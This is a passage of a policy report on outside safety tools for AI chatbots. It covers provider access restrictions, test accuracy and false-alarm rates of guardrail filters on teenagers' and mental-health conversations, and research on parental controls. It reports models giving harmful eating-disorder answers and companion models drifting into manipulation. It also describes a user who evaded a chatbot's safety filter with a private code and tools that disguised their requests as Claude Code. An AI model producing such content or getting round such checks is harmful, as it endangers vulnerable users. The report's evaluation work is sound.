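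The disputes over Windsurf and Cursor concerned developers' access. Anthropic also restricted tools that connected to personal Claude accounts, and that case is more relevant to account delegation. People with flat-rate Claude subscriptions had been using independent coding tools such as OpenCode, which logged in with the subscriber's permission. These tools disguised their requests to Anthropic's servers as coming from Claude Code, the company's own tool.

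Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from using its customers' subscriptions in January 2026 and gave technical instability as the main reason, VentureBeat reported. In February, it published terms that allowed personal account logins only in Claude Code and on its Claude site, according to a blogger's timeline, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Google restricted some Gemini subscribers without warning that month, for similar reasons. OpenAI instead let several outside coding tools use its customers' Codex subscriptions.

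Cost was probably an important reason for Anthropic. An agent can send thousands of requests in the time a person sends a few dozen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen closer to 80-fold (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*). From April 5, subscribers had to buy extra usage or pay API prices to use outside tools such as OpenClaw (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*, 2026). In May, Anthropic restored the tools to paid plans but gave them a separate monthly allowance (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026).

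The cost argument applies much less to a safety monitor, because software that copies a teenager's finished chats doesn't make the model generate anything and so uses very little of the provider's computing power. But the February terms were broad enough to rule out a monitor that used a Claude login.

### OpenAI's approval rule

Since November 20, 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to run a service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) exempts an application that only uses a model for its own features, so the homework tutor's developer wouldn't have to apply. Approved companies must meet OpenAI's safety requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

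There are good reasons for such a rule. Many of these services are cheap resellers. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) cites an audit in which resold models performed up to 47% worse than the official versions and failed about 46% of identity tests, which suggests that some customers weren't getting the model they had paid for. The article also reports that OpenAI wants users banned from one reseller to be banned from the others. But it argues that lost revenue mattered more to OpenAI than quality, since some resellers charged only 5% to 30% of the official price.

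The rule may also affect safety companies. Some outside filters work as gateways, so a customer's requests pass through the filter company's servers on their way to the model. Cloudflare (2026), for example, offers a gateway that shows businesses how their staff and AI agents use AI. OpenAI's policy doesn't say whether a gateway needs approval if it only checks traffic for customers who have their own OpenAI accounts. If so, a company that sells checks on OpenAI's models would need OpenAI's permission to operate.

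The same policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" but permits evaluation and benchmarking within its other limits, so a toolmaker can't be sure whether it is allowed to test its filter. The policy also forbids monitoring people's private information without their authorisation. This protects people from spying but leaves open whether a parent's permission is enough when the person being monitored is 15.

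Toolmakers may also have to wait for new models. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, by 龙, summarises reporting by The Information that the Trump administration, concerned about hackers, has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages and approve customers one by one. That concern is understandable, but a small safety company could wait a long time for approval.

### Did the closures protect users?

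The friend-data cut is the best example of a closure that protected people, because it ended the collection of data from millions who hadn't agreed to it. OpenAI's approval rule also addresses a real problem, but it is too new for anyone to judge how the company will apply it. Apple and Google had legitimate privacy concerns, but their later changes suggest that their first rules were stricter than necessary.

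The Vine and Windsurf cases support the view that companies use their control over an interface against competitors. Anthropic said so almost openly in the Windsurf case. Unfollow Everything and CrowdTangle are consistent with the suspicion that platforms dislike tools that reduce use of the service or make it look bad, though the evidence about motives is less direct. Twitter and Reddit raised prices mostly for financial reasons.

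A company's motives can be hard to prove, but a law wouldn't necessarily have to require that proof. Twitter's new prices would have harmed Block Party's users whatever Musk intended. A fair developer access duty that only banned discrimination might not have helped, because Twitter could have charged every company the same $42,000. To keep such a tool running, the law would have needed to limit the price or require an exemption like Reddit's.

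Past closures also give some idea of how providers would respond to a mandate. Facebook, Apple and Anthropic all had plausible security or capacity reasons for restricting outside software, and most access laws allow exceptions for security. A regulator could ask whether the company applied the same restriction to its own products and partners, and whether a narrower rule would have worked. Facebook would have struggled with the first question if it had kept friends' data open to Airbnb. Apple's 2019 reversal is strong evidence that a narrower rule would have worked. Facebook's basic decision to stop apps from collecting data about people's friends would have largely held up on both questions.

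## How accurate are outside filters on AI conversations?

An open interface helps a family only if the tool using it can detect danger. In recent tests, the best specialised filters caught about nine in ten harmful messages, but some widely used ones caught fewer than one in ten exchanges researchers considered risky for teenagers. Because harmful messages are rare, even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can raise more false alarms than real ones.

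### How a guardrail model decides

A guardrail model works from a written policy that describes each kind of content to catch. The filter's software puts the policy and the text into one prompt, and the model returns a verdict. In *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, the prompt contained 11 categories of risk to young people, followed by part of a chat. The model had to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the chat was unsafe, list the relevant categories on the second.

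The language model that gives the one-word verdict calculates a probability for each word it could write next, and the filter can use the probability of "unsafe" as a risk score. Whoever runs the filter sets a threshold and acts on any text that scores above it. Suppose the girl's question about skipping meals scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it and any harmless questions with the same score, while 0.7 would let them all through.

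Some guardrail models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, have a fixed policy. Llama Guard lets customers write their own, but *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that it learned from examples sorted into general categories. So it may follow an unusual policy badly. Customers don't always control the threshold for flagging content either. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails return a verdict without an explicit score, according to *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guardrail models.

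Simpler filters search for listed words or patterns. FINOS considers them effective for things like email addresses but weak on subtler problems. A keyword filter could flag a pupil's essay on anorexia but miss the girl's question, which doesn't name an illness.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

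Suppose a monitoring company checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. With 90% recall, its filter catches 900 of these and misses 100. Even a 2% false positive rate produces 19,980 wrong flags, because it applies to 999,000 harmless messages. Only about 4% of the flags are then correct. If the company cut the false positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall, the wrong flags would fall to 999 and about 47% of the flags would be correct.

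With the first filter, parents would get 22 false alarms for every real one. A child who sends 20 messages a day would set off about 12 false alarms a month, and her parents would probably soon stop reading the alerts. With the second filter, they would get a false alarm less than once a month. A company can also have trained staff check each flag before it alerts anyone, as OpenAI does, but that costs money and slows the alert.

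For blocking, the false positive rate matters more than precision because it determines how often the filter blocks harmless questions. At a rate of 2%, a pupil would lose about one harmless question in 50. A tool could use a low threshold for mild steps, such as showing a helpline number, and a higher one for blocking a reply or alerting a parent.

Both risk and false flags can look more common when counted by conversation instead of by message. Farinhas and colleagues collected 67 mental health conversations in which psychologists played patients. Only 3.7% of the patients' messages showed a risk of harm, but a quarter of the conversations contained at least one such message. A long conversation also gives a filter more chances to make a mistake. At a false positive rate of 2% per message, a harmless conversation with 17 user messages has a 29% chance of at least one false flag, if the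 errors are independent.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often suicidal thoughts or self-harm came up in real conversations on Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found either one in six of the 600. A language model used as a judge flagged those six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 involved self-harm, as might be the case on a homework chatbot, about 11% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

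### How the filters score in tests

The same filter can do well in one test and badly in another. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter from Verily, a health technology company, with OpenAI's free moderation service and a guardrail model from NVIDIA. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of which portrayed people in crisis, Verily's filter caught 99% of the crises, NVIDIA's 76% and OpenAI's 42%. On 794 messages written by people, OpenAI's service caught 88% of the crises.

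Verily's filter wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless messages in the simulated set. Many of those harmless messages were about subjects like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. The filter wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless human-written messages. Most of the researchers work for Verily, but their results still show why a buyer should ask what kind of harmless text a vendor used in its tests.

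Yu and colleagues tested filters on young people's exchanges with chatbots. Fifteen participants aged 13 to 21 shared 344 conversations, and language models generated many more. OpenAI's service flagged 5% of the risky exchanges, Llama Guard 3 flagged 8% and Perspective flagged 23%. The researchers counted many subtler risks, including manipulation, bad advice and harm to learning, which most of these filters weren't designed to catch, so these figures don't measure how often the filters miss suicidal messages.

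Giving the filters a policy written for teenagers helped only some of them. With the policy in its prompt, a guardrail model called Aegis improved its recall from 45% to 66%, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at 8%. YouthSafe, a version of Aegis trained further on similar exchanges, reached 89% recall and 88% precision. But high precision was much easier to reach because nearly two-thirds of the test exchanges were risky. The published figures imply that YouthSafe wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless exchanges, far too many for automatic alerts.

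Farinhas and colleagues, who work mainly for the digital health company Sword Health, compared filters set to catch 90% of the risky messages in the psychologists' role-play. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 6.6% of the harmless messages, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 8.4%, and the researchers' own filter, MindGuard, flagged 3.1%. Smaller versions of the general filters flagged 71% and 82%, which made them practically useless at this setting. This is a problem for any tool that runs a small model on a child's phone to avoid sending messages elsewhere. But the test contained only about 40 risky messages, so small differences between the filters mean little.

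Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq, a commercial service for platforms with young users. The test covered bullying, gambling and four kinds of fraud, mostly in messages between people. In English, Tuteliq caught 89% of the harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. It caught at least as large a share of the harmful cases in Ukrainian and in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. A company engaged by Tuteliq's maker paid for the study, although Tuzhykov controlled the design and the conclusions.

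Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's test messages. A few came from a model that wrote none of the main test set, and Tuteliq did worse on those, catching 19 of 28 harmful cases. The headline figure may therefore be too high. Tuteliq caught 95% of messages from people doing harm but only 64% of reports by bystanders, such as a child who tells a chatbot that her friend is being bullied. In the gambling category, its scores separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, yet it recommended no action on 14% of the harmful ones. The vendor could probably fix that without changing the model.

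The table combines results from these four studies. Its last column assumes that one text in 1,000 is harmful, as in the worked example. Several tests used harmless texts designed to resemble harmful ones, so the filters would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

| Filter | Test | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Correct flags at 1 harmful text in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
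| OpenAI moderation | Simulated crisis messages | 42% | 0.1% | 27% |
| OpenAI moderation | Human-written crisis messages | 88% | 10% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | Young people's chatbot exchanges | 5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Verily | Simulated crisis messages | 99% | 0.8% | 11% |
| Verily | Human-written crisis messages | 98% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Young people's chatbot exchanges | 8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
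| Llama Guard 3, larger version | Mental health role-play | 90% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | Mental health role-play | 90% | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| MindGuard, larger version | Mental health role-play | 90% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| YouthSafe | Young people's chatbot exchanges | 89% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Tuteliq | Fraud, gambling and bullying, in English | 89% | 1.3% | 6% |

OpenAI's 27% figure is based on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages, and the service missed 523 of the 900 crises. None of the filters in the table both catches most of the harm and comes close to the 0.1% false positive rate in the worked example.

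### Specialised filters and general models

*BELLS-O* (2026) compares 33 systems from 17 developers. It divides outside filters into specialised models trained to detect harm and general models, such as GPT or Claude, that a customer asks to act as a judge. An earlier study in the same series, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found that general models with a very simple prompt consistently beat specialised commercial filters at recognising misuse. It concluded that none of the five commercial products was good enough for high-stakes settings.

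If that result holds for child safety, fair developer access matters more, because the best available filter for ChatGPT conversations might be a model that a monitoring company rents from OpenAI or one of its competitors. Large models are slower and cost more per message, but this is a smaller problem for alerts than for in-line filtering.

A detector built for social media may not work on chatbots. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren use a self-harm detector as their example. They report that filters trained on people's posts perform drastically worse on machine-written text, with so many false refusals that they become almost unusable. Companies that monitor social media would therefore need to retest their software before offering it for AI accounts.

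### Companion chats

Companion apps are harder to filter, because a reply can harm a user without containing anything that an ordinary policy forbids. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a lonely or troubled user and steer the conversation towards harmful behaviour, while another played the companion. Across ten companion models, 10% of one-turn conversations became unsafe, compared with 28% of seven-turn conversations. In most of the unsafe longer conversations, the companion's first reply had been acceptable.

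The researchers then tested filters on the replies. Their published scores imply that Llama Guard 3 caught 16% of the unsafe replies and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 46%, even with a policy written for companion apps. Llama Guard did not correctly identify any cases of manipulation, control, disregard for the user or unfaithfulness in a simulated relationship. A new filter, CompanionGuard, caught 74% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 27% of the acceptable ones.

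General models instead flagged too many acceptable replies. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 73% of the acceptable ones. The test was unusually difficult because most of its acceptable examples came from just before a conversation went wrong. The labels were also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 supplied them, but when tested as a filter, it agreed with its own labels only 72% of the time. Some of the poor scores probably reflect unclear categories, and a law that required tools to detect "manipulation" would have the same problem.

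### What one message doesn't show

A filter that checks each message separately might miss a worrying pattern across messages. A girl's question about the calories in an apple is harmless on its own, but it is worrying if she asks thirty similar questions in two weeks and mentions that she has stopped having lunch.

Many filters can also read earlier messages, but they vary in how well they use them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested filters on longer conversations written by people. Its measure equals 1 if a filter gives every harmful conversation a higher score than every harmless one, and 0.5 if the filter is guessing. Qwen3Guard reached 0.997, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695. But Qwen3Guard caught fewer than half of the unsafe replies in the companion test, so a filter that does well on long conversations can still miss some kinds of harm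 in them.

Researchers know little about how detection changes when warning signs are spread across a conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that most tests put the distress into a single message. It found no earlier test that compared this with spreading the same signs through an otherwise identical conversation. It also describes a study of 15-turn conversations containing indirect, culturally specific signs of suicidal intent, in which GPT-5 mentioned the risk in 42% of its responses and the older GPT-4o in 8%. This suggests that providers' own safeguards miss such signs too.

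Some users develop a private language that a safety filter can miss. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who told Ash that certain shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and different levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's separate safety filter didn't react. Without the earlier explanation, neither a filter nor a human reader who joined halfway through could have interpreted the later messages.

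MindGuard reads the earlier part of a conversation but doesn't track a person across sessions. Account delegation could help by letting a tool store and compare chats over several weeks. Anthropic's hook for employers sends the conversation so far, which is enough to detect warning signs within one chat. A keyboard monitor can also collect a child's messages over several weeks, but it doesn't see the replies, so it would miss an AI companion that gradually encourages her to stop seeing her friends.

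### Whose speech gets flagged

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Perspective. They used four datasets, each split evenly between hateful and harmless text. They also changed the group named in otherwise identical neutral sentences and compared the scores.

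The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including slurs that a group had reclaimed and replies that opposed hatred. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

All five services also missed hatred that didn't use obvious slurs. On one collection of such text, much of it written by a language model, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples while flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. Its underlying scores separated hateful from harmless text much better than its verdicts did, so a lower threshold might have caught many more of the hateful examples. Hartmann and colleagues want vendors to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

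Researchers had found similar problems in earlier software. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of white Americans' English. Software trained on such labels can learn to treat a dialect as a sign of hate speech. Another flaw was that a single author had written 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones in one well-known training collection, so a model could score well by learning that person's style.

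The 2025 audit tested 2024 versions of the services on hate speech in online posts, so its exact figures don't carry over to a filter for eating disorders. But a monitor with the same weakness might alert parents when a gay teenager asks a chatbot how to come out, even though the question contains no sign of danger. A certification test for outside tools should therefore report false alarms separately for different groups, dialects and languages.

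### Does a second filter add protection?

Suppose a provider's own safeguards miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the worked example, and an outside filter has 90% recall. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the outside filter catches 90 of those 100. If both miss the same messages, it catches none of them and only gives the family extra false alarms.

The study of Ash gives some evidence that a chatbot and a separate filter can make different mistakes. Ash's chatbot is trained to recognise suicide risk and self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* explains that the filter checks the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies or internal workings. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the filter had missed, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

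That result is stronger evidence for the chatbot's training than for the filter. The clinicians reviewed only conversations that the filter hadn't flagged, so the study doesn't show how often the filter caught a danger that the chatbot had missed, which is the figure that matters for an access mandate. Slingshot AI built both the chatbot and the filter, and it employs most of the researchers.

Farinhas and colleagues had a language model play patients who revealed a crisis partway through a conversation. On its own, the open-weight model GLM-4.6 failed to respond properly in 25.1% of these conversations. Adding the MindGuard filter lowered the figure to 7.6%, a 70% reduction. The strongest general-purpose filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, reduced failures by 44%.

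In this experiment, a flag from the filter added an instruction for the chatbot to respond to the danger, rather than blocking anything. An outside tool limited to "allow" or "deny", as on Claude Enterprise, couldn't do the same, and blocking a message from someone in crisis might leave that person without a helpful answer. To get this benefit, an in-line filtering duty would have to let tools send the provider a warning that changes how the chatbot replies, but it wouldn't have to let them write the reply.

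An outside filter can help most when the model's own safeguards are weak. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a model that answered 349 of 520 plainly harmful requests. With an outside filter on its input, it answered only two. But the filter also caused most of the wrongful refusals, blocking 24 harmless prompts, while the model refused three of those that got through.

Leading models already refuse nearly all blatant requests of this kind, so an outside filter can add little. Eating disorders may be an exception. Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 54% of GPT-5.2's answers to prompts about eating disorders and in 40% of Gemini 3 Flash's. They tested the models through the API, without the extra protections of a teenager's ChatGPT account, and both companies have since released newer models. Still, those failures left plenty of room for an outside filter to help the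 15-year-old.

Whether an outside filter makes the same errors as the AI provider's own safeguards depends partly on how it was built. A company that checks ChatGPT's replies with another OpenAI model might miss some of the same things as OpenAI's safeguards. Many independent filters are also built on a few large companies' models. MindGuard is a retrained version of Qwen3Guard, and both YouthSafe and CompanionGuard are based on Llama Guard. But further training can change a model's errors a great deal. CompanionGuard, for example, performs much better than the original Llama Guard.

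Providers can monitor activity inside a model that outside tools can't see. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters miss important signals as a result. None of the three access duties would give outside tools this information. A provider could check both the internal activity and the text, and those two checks might overlap less than two filters that read the same text.

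Strengthening filters eventually brings smaller gains. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) found that larger filter budgets reduced the rate of harmful output from every model tested, but the rate levelled off above zero. Filters are also less reliable against people who try to get past them.

A regulator could measure the benefit of an outside tool by running the same conversations through a provider's product with and without it, then counting the dangerous replies that only the outside tool caught and the harmless ones that only it blocked. Both counts would depend on the combination of tool and product, so a filter that greatly improves a companion app might add little to ChatGPT's version for teenagers.

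## Do outside tools help the people who use them?

A tool can detect a dangerous message and still not help anyone. The girl's father might miss the alert about skipping meals, or handle it so badly that she moves to a chatbot he doesn't know about. Research on parental controls shows mixed results and mostly small effects, and much of it predates today's AI chatbots. The clearest evidence that outside software can help its users comes from an experiment with adults on X.

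### Forty studies of parental controls

In *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023) reviewed research published between 2010 and 2021 on filters, time limits and monitoring software. They kept 40 studies from 1,656 search results, and 30 of those reported what happened when families used the tools.

Seventeen studies found some benefit, such as less exposure to pornography or less cyberbullying. Twelve found no change. Six found that controls restricted useful activities, such as socialising online, and eight found harm, such as family conflict or distrust. Some studies found more than one kind of result. These counts don't show that the benefits outweigh the harms, because they weigh tiny and large effects equally.

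Two-thirds of the 30 studies were surveys, which can't easily separate cause from effect. If children with parental controls report less bullying, the software may have protected them, but their parents may also be more involved in other ways. Surveys can also make the software look less effective than it is, since some parents install controls only after something has gone wrong.

Only one study compared children's online experiences before and after their families began using controls. It followed American girls who had been maltreated. The girls had fewer risky experiences online when their parents took an active interest in their safety, but the software alone made no difference.

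Even the favourable results were often weak. In a European survey, filters accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in children's exposure to sexual content, and the British data showed no effect. Pupils at an Australian school saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but the school had also started teaching media literacy and punishing offenders more severely.

A Russian survey linked parental controls to less exposure to unhealthy weight-loss material, which is relevant to the 15-year-old. It also linked them to weaker digital skills. In Latvia, researchers who followed children for a year found that parental controls predicted later compulsive internet use, and they attributed this to overly strict parenting.

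Stoilova and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support relying on parental controls alone, though the tools can help in families that also talk openly and agree on rules. Hardly anyone had tested the tools properly, so the lack of firm proof doesn't show that they are useless.

The review's search ended in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a filter that blocks pornographic websites does a very different job from a monitor that reads chatbot conversations. The older research is therefore most useful for predicting whether families would install a monitor if a law on account delegation let them connect one, and how their children would react. It has little bearing on fair developer access.

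### How many families would use them?

Few parents use the controls that social platforms offer. Fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent supervising them through the platforms' own tools, according to press reports from March 2024 cited by the California State Assembly. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenagers' accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. That was almost two years before Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which apply some protections automatically, so the figure may have changed. According to Hutch Post, Meta hasn't disclosed what share of parents use its controls.

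Controls on devices are more popular. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 American parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17, carried out in February and March 2025. About 51% of parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on game consoles. TikTok and a video game industry group collaborated on the research.

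These figures suggest that parents are more willing to set up one device than to configure every app on it. A monitor that covered several chatbots at once might therefore attract more families than separate controls in each chatbot. But part of the gap may come from how it was measured, because parents in a survey can overstate what they do. The figures also don't show how many families have bought an outside tool or would connect one to an AI account.

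An access mandate would address only some of the reasons parents give for not using parental controls. In a survey by Ipsos (2023), 60% of the parents who didn't use them said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% didn't know about the tools, and 13% thought the tools didn't work. Better access could make the tools more effective, and companies would probably advertise them more, but most of the parents who trust their children would still see no need for them.

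Low uptake limits how much a mandate could reduce harm among children in general. But the families who want a monitor could benefit a great deal, because they may be the ones with a child who has already been in danger. The California State Assembly also cites research in which better-off parents were better placed to use the most effective strategies, so the children who most need help may not get it.

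### How children respond

Children who review monitoring apps mostly rate them poorly. In a 2018 study, *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues examined 29,272 Google Play reviews and found 736 that children aged 8 to 19 had evidently written. Those reviews covered 37 apps, and 76% gave one star, the lowest rating. The children's ratings averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.7 from the other reviewers, who were presumably mostly parents.

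In about a third of their low-rated reviews, children complained that the apps were too restrictive, and in nearly a quarter they objected to the invasion of privacy. In others, they accused their parents of using software instead of talking to them. Qustodio received 80 of the 736 reviews.

People who post reviews tend to have strong opinions, so the share of all monitored children who feel this way may not be three-quarters. The reviews date from 2012 to 2016, and the apps have changed since then. One in five of the child reviewers gave three stars or more. Some of them said an app helped them control their phone use or kept them safe, and others liked having more room to negotiate with their parents. Their comments give some support to the Senate version of Sammy's Law, which lets teenagers decide for themselves from age 13 whether to connect a tool.

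The same research group surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers, aged 13 to 17, about monitoring apps on phones (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, in *A Matter of Control or Safety?*). Ghosh and colleagues reported that teenagers under more parental control faced more online risks. This may only mean that worried parents supervise more closely, but it is still a reason not to assume that closer monitoring makes children safer.

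According to the California State Assembly, the British regulator Ofcom reported in 2024 that 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade their parents' supervision and 68% knew of ways to do it. On an iPhone, a child can suspend some monitoring by turning off Wi-Fi, because Apple doesn't let outside apps monitor mobile data.

Account delegation would close that loophole, but it wouldn't cover an account parents don't know about. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to Parental Controls* advises parents to look into a sudden drop in notifications, which may mean a child has got around the software. A system update or a power cut can cause the same drop, so parents may struggle to tell what caused it.

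How many families use a monitoring tool and how many teenagers evade it can matter more than how accurate it is. Suppose 1,000 teenagers ask a chatbot something dangerous, 10% of their families have a monitor, and 40% of the monitored teenagers evade it. If the software catches 90% of the remaining messages, 54 families get an alert. Raising that rate to 99% would alert only about five more families, while doubling the number of families with a monitor would alert 54 more. The real numbers could be quite different, especially if teenagers in trouble are more likely to hide their chats, but a regulator that tested only the software would miss most of the reasons families get no alert.

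Monitoring could also discourage a child from asking for help. If the girl knows that her father will hear about any mention of food, she may stop asking the chatbot about it. That protects her from a list of tricks, but she may also miss the careful answer that would have sent her to a doctor. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 89% of children said they felt comfortable telling a parent when something online made them feel unsafe. A tool that damaged that trust could do more harm than its alerts prevented.

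When asked whether it recommended monitoring programs like Bark, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended alternatives, such as a family safety plan that teenagers help to write. In its answer, last updated in July 2023, it argued that monitoring and strict rules make it harder for teenagers to learn to handle risks themselves. It also acknowledged that household rules don't seem to reduce children's exposure to online risks, so its preferred approach lacks strong proof too. It advised parents who still want to use monitoring software to combine it with open communication.

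### What the toolmakers' own figures show

Aura, which sells monitoring apps, reported in its *State of the Youth Report 2024* (2024) that 88% of parents rated tools for tracking their children's apps and internet activity as at least moderately helpful. This figure measures parents' opinions of such tools in general. It doesn't show that children whose families use Aura are safer than other children. A parent may feel reassured by an app that misses most warning signs because it rarely sends alerts.

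A count of alerts would not be much better evidence. If Bark or Qustodio sent a million alerts about self-harm, a buyer would still need to know how many were correct, how many told parents something new, and whether the children then got help. Although Sammy's Law wouldn't require it, toolmakers could find out by asking a random sample of families a few weeks after an alert, and an independent researcher could check the answers.

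### An experiment on X

The best test of outside software used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Science, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,256 American adults during the 2024 presidential campaign. All of them supported one of the two main parties and had at least some political posts in their feeds.

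A 2024 preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, explains how the software worked. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile, and the server could move it further down the feed before the participant saw it, without X having to build anything.

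The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. One, with 727 people, tested the effect of having the extension move hostile posts down the feed, and the other, with 529, tested the effect of adding more of them. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed in the usual order. The study lasted ten days, but the researchers used the first three only to record normal behaviour.

After a week's treatment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The effect was small, although Stanford University (2025) compares a two-point shift to about three years of change in the American population. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-point result ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true benefit of seeing fewer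 hostile posts could have been close to zero.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but the difference had faded by the day after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. This suggests that a filter of this kind needn't reduce use of a platform much, although a larger study might have detected a small drop.

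The experiment also supports the worry that some filters would deepen division, because the same extension made people more hostile when the researchers set it to add hostile posts. But the results don't show that people would choose such a filter for themselves. The researchers assigned the filters at random and paid participants $20 to finish the study, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

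### How far does this carry over to chatbots?

The experiment is more relevant to in-line filtering than to the other two duties. It is good evidence that outside software can use a language model to change what people see, and that this can affect how they feel.

The results apply less well to a teenager using ChatGPT. A chat has no other posts to replace a blocked reply. The participants were adult volunteers with no reason to evade the software, while a monitored 15-year-old might have one. The extension also worked only in desktop browsers.

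The experiment also doesn't show whether users would put up with a slower service, because the extension added about three seconds when people first opened their feeds in the control groups too. A three-second wait before every reply in a conversation could annoy people much more.

The MindGuard experiment probably comes closest to testing whether outside tools help chatbot users. In it, a separate filter helped a chatbot respond to crises, but the patients were simulated, so nobody could observe whether a real person would have felt better or sought help. The study based on Aura's keyboard records didn't test whether monitoring protected the children. None of this research tests whether an outside monitor improves the lives of teenagers who use chatbots.

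### How do the companies' own tools compare?

First-party controls on social media have done poorly in tests. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by the children's advocacy group Fairplay and its partners, reports on 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for teenagers on Instagram. The testers included Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy.

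Researchers created accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents and adults who might approach a child. They then acted out situations in which each feature should have worked. They rated 30 of the 47 features (64%) as ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and only eight worked as Meta had described.

Meta's list included features it had already withdrawn, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of Instagram's current protections fail. Fairplay also campaigns for stricter laws. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools. It said teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, Hutch Post reported. Fairplay complains that Meta could easily publish measurements of how well its tools protect teenagers but doesn't.

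A high school senior got a similar result in the spring of 2025, when he set up an Instagram account for an imaginary 16-year-old boy. He told The Washington Post (2025) that over two weeks, Instagram recommended at least 28 videos describing sexual acts. This was only one account, but the filter should have been on by default.

In 2026, researchers tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Horváth (2026) reported in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* that 51 failed. Nine never worked, 34 gave inadequate protection and eight were too deep in the settings for a child to find. The platforms disputed several findings. The researchers didn't test the tools that parents control from their own accounts, which are the closest equivalent to a monitoring app.

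In an internal study called Project MYST, Meta and the University of Chicago found that time limits and restricted access had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use of social media. The research came to light during a trial in Los Angeles, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). The finding also counts against outside tools, because many of them offer parents the same limits.

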